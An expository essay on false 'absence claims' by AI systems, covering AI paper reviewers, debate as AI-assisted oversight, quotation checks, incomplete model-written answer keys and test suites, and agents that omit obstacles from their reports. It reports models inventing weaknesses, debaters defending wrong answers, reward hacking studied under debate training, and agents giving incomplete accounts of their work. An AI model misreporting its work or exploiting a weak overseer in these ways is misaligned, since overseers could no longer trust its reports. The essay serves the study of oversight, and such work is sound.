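Datasets of reviews seldom label absence claims separately. Ou and colleagues excluded most of them by design. Their annotators marked 168 weaknesses in 60 reviews, including only those that dispute a claim in the reviewed paper. They skipped complaints about missing related work and other omissions, although Ou and colleagues consider these valuable and arguably harder to identify.

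Some absence claims remain under the label "insufficient evidence". A reviewer who writes that a claim has insufficient evidence may mean that the paper has no experiment on it or that the experiment is too small. A single passage could refute the first criticism but not the second, which is a judgement. In a trial of the labels, five annotators agreed only moderately on "insufficient evidence" (an alpha of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and even less on "contradictory evidence" (0.18).

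Ou and colleagues also had models edit reviewers' comments to make them more specific. One reviewer had asked what evidence supported the claim on line 146 that combining two improvements worked best. GPT-4o changed this to "The paper lacks empirical evidence to support the claim". The edit removed the line number and turned a question into a claim that the evidence was missing. If the evidence was in an appendix, the edited comment would be false, while the original question would have been harmless.

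In another test, Ou and colleagues gave models a claim taken from a paper and asked them to find a weakness in it. GPT-4o classified more than 80% of the models' criticisms as different from those of the human reviewers. In some criticisms, the model wrongly denied that the paper comments on the claim, even though the claim came from that paper. Ou and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the four models date from early 2025 or before.

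Ma and colleagues sort weaknesses into 17 types, several of which also combine absence with poor quality. For example, "Missing or Inadequate Comparative and Component Analysis" covers both absent and insufficient ablations. This label might therefore be correct for a paper with a small ablation, even though it would be false to claim that the paper has none.

Ma and colleagues' training data show how a reviewer's false claim that something is missing could pass into a model. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite reviewers' complaints as more useful feedback, with the authors' replies as background. In one case, a reviewer asked why a method needed two components. The authors replied that experiments in the main paper and an appendix validated one of the components on four existing methods. The rewritten feedback still includes a request for an additional table that tests this component on several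 existing methods. That request was fair if the authors added the appendix in response to the review, but if the appendix was in the original submission, the example trains the model to request an experiment that the paper already contains.

The test set should contain fewer of these false claims of absence, because human annotators kept an example only if the authors' reply included a concrete revision. That filter would remove any example where the reply merely points to the right page. This makes the remaining criticisms more reliable, but it also discards naturally occurring false claims for which the authors have already pointed to the passage that disproves them.

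### AI reviewers and weaknesses that a paper doesn't have

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers report weaknesses that a paper does not have. They paired papers with types of weakness that none of the human reviewers had raised. GPT-5.4 then read each full paper, including any appendices, and kept the pair only if it judged the weakness absent. For example, a paper without a running-time analysis passed this screen if none of its claims depended on one. An author checked 29 of the 360 remaining pairs and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 27.

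Each AI reviewer received a paper and a type of weakness, and was told to answer "None" if the paper had no weakness of that type. The first column of results shows how often the AI reviewer reported a weakness when human reviewers had raised one of that type.

| Model | Reported a weakness that reviewers had raised | Reported a weakness judged absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.7% | 60.3% |
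| DeepReviewer-14B | 95.0% | 87.8% |
| ActReview, first training stage | 96.2% | 28.6% |
| ActReview, both stages | 95.4% | 21.7% |

DeepReviewer-14B, a model built to write reviews, reported a weakness for almost every question. ActReview declined to name one far more often, although its training data contained no cases where "None" was correct. Its second training stage used reinforcement learning, which gave zero reward to criticisms that invented content or addressed the wrong type of weakness. Ma and colleagues think this is why it declined more often after that stage.

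Ma and colleagues propose reviewing a whole paper by asking about all 17 types in turn. Suppose four of them apply. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.1 would report about four types that apply and nine that don't, so 31% of the types it reported would be correct. ActReview would report about four that apply and three that don't, so 57% would be correct. Both shares could be lower in practice, because the test favoured types from categories that no reviewer had mentioned, which are easier to rule out than types similar to a real weakness.

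These percentages aren't false-absence rates, because the test counted whether a model reported anything and didn't examine each criticism. Some of the 17 types concern unclear writing or unrealistic assumptions, and a model can criticise a weak experiment without denying that it exists. GPT-5.4 may also have overlooked some real weaknesses. A tester could measure false absences directly by running the quotation-based checker on the AI reviews. To compare the models with human reviewers, the tester would need both to have read the same versions of the same papers.

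### Finding real gaps with a checklist

A good reviewer also has to notice what a paper really lacks. Liu and colleagues grouped thousands of criticisms from past reviews into checklists of different lengths. The longer the checklist, the narrower its questions, which range from whether the baselines are adequate to whether the paper reports experiments on certain named datasets.

They then tested whether a model with a checklist could find 32 gaps that human reviewers had reported and the checker had upheld. The model answered every question on the checklist and marked whether the paper had a gap there.

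| Questions in the checklist | Known gaps found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 96.9% |
| 100 | 93.8% |
| 500 | 68.8% |
| 2,000 | 34.4% |
| 6,000 | 21.9% |

The short checklists look much better, but the scoring favours them. The model gets credit for reporting any gap under the right question. If the real problem is a missing comparison with one particular method, a complaint about a different baseline would count as finding it. A model that reported a gap for every question would score 100%, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the model reported gaps that weren't there.

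The main experiments used the 100-question checklist, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed on the checklist's items much more often than reviewers of different papers did. Simulated AI reviewers went through the list and were told to search the whole paper before calling anything missing, and to quote a sentence from the paper for each criticism. When the criticism is that something is missing, the quotation can show where the material belongs, but it can't prove that the material is missing.

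A shared checklist makes reviewers more consistent, but any error in it reaches all of them. Liu and colleagues express this trade-off as

mean squared error = variance / N + bias²

where N is the number of reviewers, the variance measures how much their individual scores differ, and the bias is how far the checklist shifts the average score. Adding reviewers reduces the first term but not the second. If a completed checklist wrongly states that a paper has no ablation, a tenth reviewer who trusts it will repeat the mistake.

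In the simulation, the checklist reduced the error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% for NeurIPS papers and 21% for ICLR papers. The advantage shrank as committees grew and disappeared at about ten reviewers for NeurIPS papers and five for ICLR papers. The target was the average score of 47 to 49 other AI reviewers, so these results show consistency with AI reviewers' scores, not accuracy about the papers.

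In a smaller study, twenty people each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with a checklist completed by Grok 4.5 and the other without. Judged against the conference's 2021 ratings, they put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist and 22% with it. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many of the gaps listed in the checklists were real, or whether participants looked for the supposedly missing material before relying on the list.

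## Debate and review when the judge cannot read everything

An area chair who doubts a reviewer's claim can check the paper. Many people who rely on AI can't check the source material because it is too long. If a company's AI agents produce thousands of pages of records a day, a manager who wants to know whether any agent skipped a safety test has to use another model to read them. This is a form of AI-assisted oversight, in which a person supervises AI systems through other models' reports. If that model reports that the records contain no skipped test, it is making an absence claim about records that nobody else will read.

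In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safeguard, with two equally capable models arguing for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each model gains by exposing the other's errors, so a judge who can't check a claim may still see the opponent refute it. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false claim that a document lacks something seems to meet this condition, because a single passage can refute it, but the opponent has to find that passage.

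### Debates about stories that the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in every role. They recruited 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and covered science fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens, roughly a quarter the length of the bank's report. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

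Two debaters with access to the story each defended one answer before a judge who had not read it. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation, which the software highlighted. The judge decided when to stop and lost points for every extra round. By the end of a debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story on average.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Michael and colleagues also repeated both arrangements with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

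In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger model debaters on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, then kept the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

| Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
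|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |

In the 2024 study, human judges chose the correct answer 60% of the time without any arguments, and model judges did so 48% of the time. Debate helped, except with GPT-4 in 2023. It kept repeating itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared. All these models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

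The questions mostly asked what happened in a story or why. Neither study reports accuracy on absence claims separately. For their human judges, Khan and colleagues also removed questions with answers such as "none of the above", because those don't work when there are only two options.

### What a quotation check can confirm

A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so Khan and colleagues had a program check each quotation. It searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each quotation marked as verified or unverified and is told to trust only the verified ones. When the models could argue but not use quotations, judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Of the human judges who replied to a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

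The check confirms that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says. In one story, two visitors to Earth explain their business in Tangier. Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. A debater attributed the narrator's words to Paul. The judge saw that the words were genuine and leaned towards the wrong answer.

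The check also can't confirm that something is absent from the story. If a debater says that the story never mentions brain implants, there is no quotation to look up. A program could search for "brain implant" and find nothing, but the story might still describe one as a chip behind the ear.

The instructions to the debaters made it harder to defend a true absence claim, because each debater was supposed to point out when the opponent's argument lacked direct quotations. This is sensible when the answer should be in the text. But no quotation can show that a whole story lacks something, so the opponent could make this complaint against every absence claim, true or false. A judge who relies on quotations might prefer the side that quotes a genuine but irrelevant passage.

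One published transcript shows the problem. The question was how an agency in a story prevents crime, and the adviser correctly argued for surveillance, lobotomy and other methods over brain implants. The model asking the questions pointed out that a lack of evidence for implants didn't rule them out. The adviser could only quote the story's list of treatments and argue that implants would have been on it. That argument requires the list to be complete, but the list ended with "a dozen other methods". The human judge chose the right answer with 95% confidence, but explained that the quotations supported it even if the agency also used implants, so the judge never had to decide whether the absence claim was true.

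### What an opponent's silence is worth

If nobody can quote a passage that proves an absence claim, the judge can still consider whether the opponent refuted it. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim may gain credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, which might explain why single human advisers in their study quoted more of the story per round than two human debaters did together. The judge's prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes an instruction to note claims that the other side never answered.

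How much this silence proves depends on how good the opponent is at finding passages. Let p be the probability, before the opponent replies, that the item is absent. Let d be the probability that the opponent finds and presents a witness if the document contains one. The opponent has nothing to present if the item is absent, and stays silent with probability 1 − d if it is there. By Bayes' rule,

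probability of absence after silence = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose a model makes 100 absence claims, of which 50 are true, and the opponent finds an existing witness 90% of the time. The opponent refutes 45 of the 50 false claims and leaves 55 claims unanswered, of which 50 (91%) are true. If the opponent finds only half of the witnesses, 75 claims go unanswered and 67% of them are true.

The last column of the table uses the checklist from the first section, in which two thirds of the absence claims were true.

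| Chance that the opponent presents an existing witness | Probability of absence after silence, even odds before | Probability of absence after silence, two-thirds before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The formula assumes that the opponent never defeats a true absence claim with an irrelevant passage. A quotation check prevents invented passages, but the Tangier debate shows that a judge may still accept a real passage that doesn't support the opponent's point.

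Neither study measured d, but their error analyses show that debaters with the correct answer often missed useful evidence. The honest side failed to present important evidence in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, or about 7% of all the human debates. Khan and colleagues blamed poor use of evidence for 67% of the wrong verdicts, or about 8% of debates. Both analyses covered only debates with a wrong verdict, so debaters probably missed evidence in others too, and a longer document would give them more chances to miss it.

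An adviser's failure to quote a passage is evidence that the document lacks it only if the adviser would have gained by quoting it. In one transcript, an adviser argued that a senator had reprimanded a character named Conners. The judge asked for a passage showing the reprimand, and the adviser, who needed one to win, could offer only hints. The judge correctly rejected the answer with 85% confidence.

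In another transcript, an adviser argued that nobody in a town knew a certain man because he was using a fake name. The correct answer was that he was a visitor from another star system. When the judge raised this possibility, the adviser replied that the text didn't support the idea that the townspeople knew of such a visitor. The judge found no evidence of one and leaned towards the fake name. The story does include a passage about centuries of travel between star systems, but the adviser would have lost the argument by quoting it. As in the first row of the table, the judge could therefore infer nothing from the adviser's not mentioning it.

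The most common problem with single advisers in the 2024 study was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser with the wrong answer. This happened in 74% of the wrong verdicts that followed a session with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues note that the judge can't easily tell whether an adviser is hiding a passage or has none to show.

### Opponents that don't look or share the same blind spots

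Adding an opponent helps only if the opponent has an incentive to search. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's answer, so finding a passage that damaged the other side's case raised the debater's score. A company might instead have one model write a report and a second approve it. If training rewarded the second model for quick approvals, it might never search for a passage that disproves a claim of absence, and its approval would then be no evidence that the claim is true.

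An opponent also needs time and space to reply. In a quarter of the human debates with a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. Strict word limits can also keep a rebuttal out of the debate, because an opponent who has found a witness may use the available words for another point.

If the opponent is a copy of the model that made the claim, it may miss the same evidence because it has the same training. For example, both copies may fail to recognise the same paraphrase or skip the same kind of table. If they use the same search tool, they may also receive the same incomplete set of pages.

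Suppose a set of documents contains 100 relevant passages, and a model always finds 85 of them, finds each of another 10 half the time, and never finds the last 5. Its success rate is 90%. The first copy misses an average of 10 passages, which are 5 of the uncertain ones and the 5 it can never find. The second copy finds, on average, half of those 5 uncertain passages and none of the others, so it catches only 25% of the first copy's misses. The judge should therefore use d = 0.25 instead of 0.9. If the judge starts at even odds, a failed search by the second copy raises the probability of absence only to 0.57.

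*Judging Is Not Enumerating* offers indirect evidence that repeated attempts by one model tend to miss the same things. In one test, a 14-billion-parameter model had to list every acceptable answer to a question, and a single attempt included 40% of them. Ten attempts, made with more randomness, together included only 52%. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of including each answer, ten attempts would have included more than 99%. The model answered from memory, so the overlap in what attempts miss may be smaller when models search a document.

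Shared blind spots matter most when the first model has made an honest mistake. If the model knows where the passage is and conceals it, a copy probably knows too and can quote it. Debate between copies may therefore be better at exposing lies about what is missing than at catching oversights. An opponent that is a different model, or has a different search tool, should be more likely to find what the first model missed.

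### Recent debate experiments

Later studies moved from stories to disputed facts, science and mathematics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either watching two copies of GPT-4o debate the claims or questioning a single copy. The judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% of the time after questioning a single copy.

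In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Some debaters had to deny that something existed, for example by arguing that there had never been supersonic airliners. These are claims about the world, and no single document could settle them by leaving something out.

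*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models on mathematics problems. The judge decides whether a solution's final answer is correct. The judge must also fail a solution that cites an advanced theorem without proving it, which requires noticing that a proof is missing. The judge gives one verdict on the whole solution, so the results don't show how often judges notice missing proofs.

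None of these experiments measures how well debate exposes a false claim of absence. A direct test would need documents with known contents, such as the ones Roig generated from a database. One model would claim that a named item was missing, and the other would win by quoting it. The share of false claims that the second model refuted would be d. Repeating the test with copies of one model and with models from different developers would show how much shared blind spots affect d.

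### Answer keys that leave out correct answers

Developers also use models to write answer keys, software tests and similar standards for judging other models. A reviewer of these has the same problem as the judge in a debate, because a missing answer gives the reviewer nothing to look at. *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, from August 2026, measures how often models leave out acceptable answers and how much harm this does.

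In one experiment, models received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They listed every word that fit the rule and, as a separate task, judged each word individually. Four Qwen2.5 models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.48 on listing and between 0.60 and 0.77 on judging. The larger models did better on both tasks, but the gap remained. The three smaller models scored at least 0.98 when they could write the rule as a short program and let a computer apply it, so a failure to understand the rule doesn't explain the gap.

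In the earlier test with altered answer keys, the 7-billion-parameter model caught added wrong answers about seven times as often as it restored deleted correct ones. The ratio was about six for the 14-billion model and 2.3 for the 72-billion model.

GPT-5.1 did better, catching 86% of the wrong answers and 57% of the deletions in keys of synonyms, but it also proposed additions to 84% of the keys that were already complete. Its additions therefore did not indicate that anything was missing. When the researchers gave it a list of candidate words and a mechanical rule, it caught 64% of deletions and proposed additions to 54% of complete keys, a 10-point difference that could be due to chance. The ratio of six or seven therefore applies only to the smaller models, but the results do not clearly show that GPT-5.1 could recognise an incomplete key.

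### Why a limited search can't show that a list is complete

Part of this difficulty would remain even with a perfect judge. Suppose a reviewer has a list of acceptable answers and can ask an infallible expert whether any answer is acceptable. The reviewer can check whether an entry on the list is wrong with one question, but has to think of a missing answer before asking about it.

Suppose 1,000 possible answers are not on the list, and the reviewer has time to ask the expert about only 999. The expert rejects all 999. The reviewer still can't tell whether the list is complete or the remaining answer belongs on it, because the replies would be the same in either case. This argument applies equally to people and models, and to the unread sixtieth page of the mine report as well as an answer key.

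A reviewer who knows there are 12 acceptable answers can tell that a list of 11 is missing one, though not which one. A reviewer might also guess a missing answer correctly. A partial search alone can't guarantee that the list is complete, but a reviewer can still find some omissions.

If reviewers only remove wrong entries, repeated review makes a list more accurate but not more complete. The researchers saw signs of this in a system that wrote school test questions. Among its failed open-ended questions, they counted 316 answer keys with missing answers and 33 with wrong ones. These counts are weak evidence of how common each error was, because an AI grader made the diagnoses and repeated only 25% of its failing verdicts when it marked the same questions again.

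### Training a model with an incomplete key

A flawed answer key can do more harm in training than in a single test. In reinforcement learning with an answer key, a model earns a reward when its answer matches the key. If a correct answer is missing from the key, the model earns nothing for giving it and may learn to avoid it.

To measure how much performance was lost, the researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the key came from a 14-billion-parameter model or a reference. The first task was to give a word with a stated meaning. The model-written keys lacked about half of the reference words, and models trained with them gave an accepted word 72.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for models trained with the reference.

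That figure probably overstates the harm. The reference was WordNet, a dictionary database that omits some synonyms, and the researchers used it both to train the better models and to score all of them. In a second task, the model had to name a number that met an exact condition, so the reference contained every correct answer. The model-written keys for this task contained 93% of the valid numbers, and training with them lowered scores by 1.9 points.

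Omissions caused only part of the loss on the first task. Before training, the key rejected about 11% of the model's correct answers, while 26% of the answers it rewarded were wrong. The researchers think the wrongly rewarded answers did more damage. A developer watching the training would have seen neither problem, because the model was improving by the standard of the flawed key.

### Checking the checker with a known answer

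Software tests can also reject correct programs. The researchers asked models to write test suites, sets of automatic checks that accept or reject a program. The suites from the four Qwen2.5 models rejected nearly all wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. When the researchers examined one model's suites more closely, most ran properly but expected the wrong output. Some required behaviour that the task description never mentioned.

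To fix this, the researchers run each suite on a program already known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects that program, since one wrong rejection shows that the suite is faulty. For the Qwen2.5 models, this reduced the share of correct programs that the suites rejected from 58–81% to about 5% or less, but only 20–39% of the suites remained.

Many of the discarded suites could be repaired. When the researchers replaced each wrong expected output with the output of the known-correct program, the share of usable suites from the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught about 95% of the wrong programs, but they rejected correct programs more often when other model families had written them (7.5% compared with 3.6%). This repair also requires a correct program, which a developer may not have.

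An analyst who relies on a model to read the mine report could use a similar test. Before trusting the model's list of what the report lacks, the analyst could read a few pages, note some items in them and ask the model whether the report contains each one. Any "no" would be a false absence. But passing would be weaker evidence than it is for a test suite, because faulty suites tended to reject most correct programs, so one program was usually enough to expose them. A model with a false-absence rate of 5% would pass any one check 95% of the time, and the analyst would need about 45 independent checks to have a 90% chance of catching an error.

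### When reasoning closes the gap

Most of these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. Reasoning removed most of the difficulty when a simple rule determined the answers. On the 15-word task, it raised GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98, almost as high as its score for judging words separately, and Claude Opus 4.8's listing score from 0.88 to 0.96. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each word in turn, much as the clinical checker went through a list of facts.

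Reasoning helped less with test suites, which have no such rule to apply. It narrowed but did not close the gap between writing suites and judging programs for Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.1 did not clearly improve. The researchers did not test reasoning on the synonym task, or retrain the small models with keys written by a model that reasons. The measured harm from training therefore applies to keys that a model writes in a single pass.

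### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

People who delegate work to an agent often read only its final report. Suppose an agent must add up a year's expenses from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. If the report gives a total without mentioning this, the reader will assume it covers the whole year. An agent could make this kind of missed omission without doing anything improper during the work, so checking what agents do doesn't show whether their reports are complete.

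A second model that reads only the expense report has no false sentence about the March file to challenge. It would also need the agent's log, so it could find the failed attempt to open the file and check whether the report mentions that failure. The report could also include a required field for files the agent couldn't open. A careless agent might still write "none", but one line of the log could refute that claim of absence.
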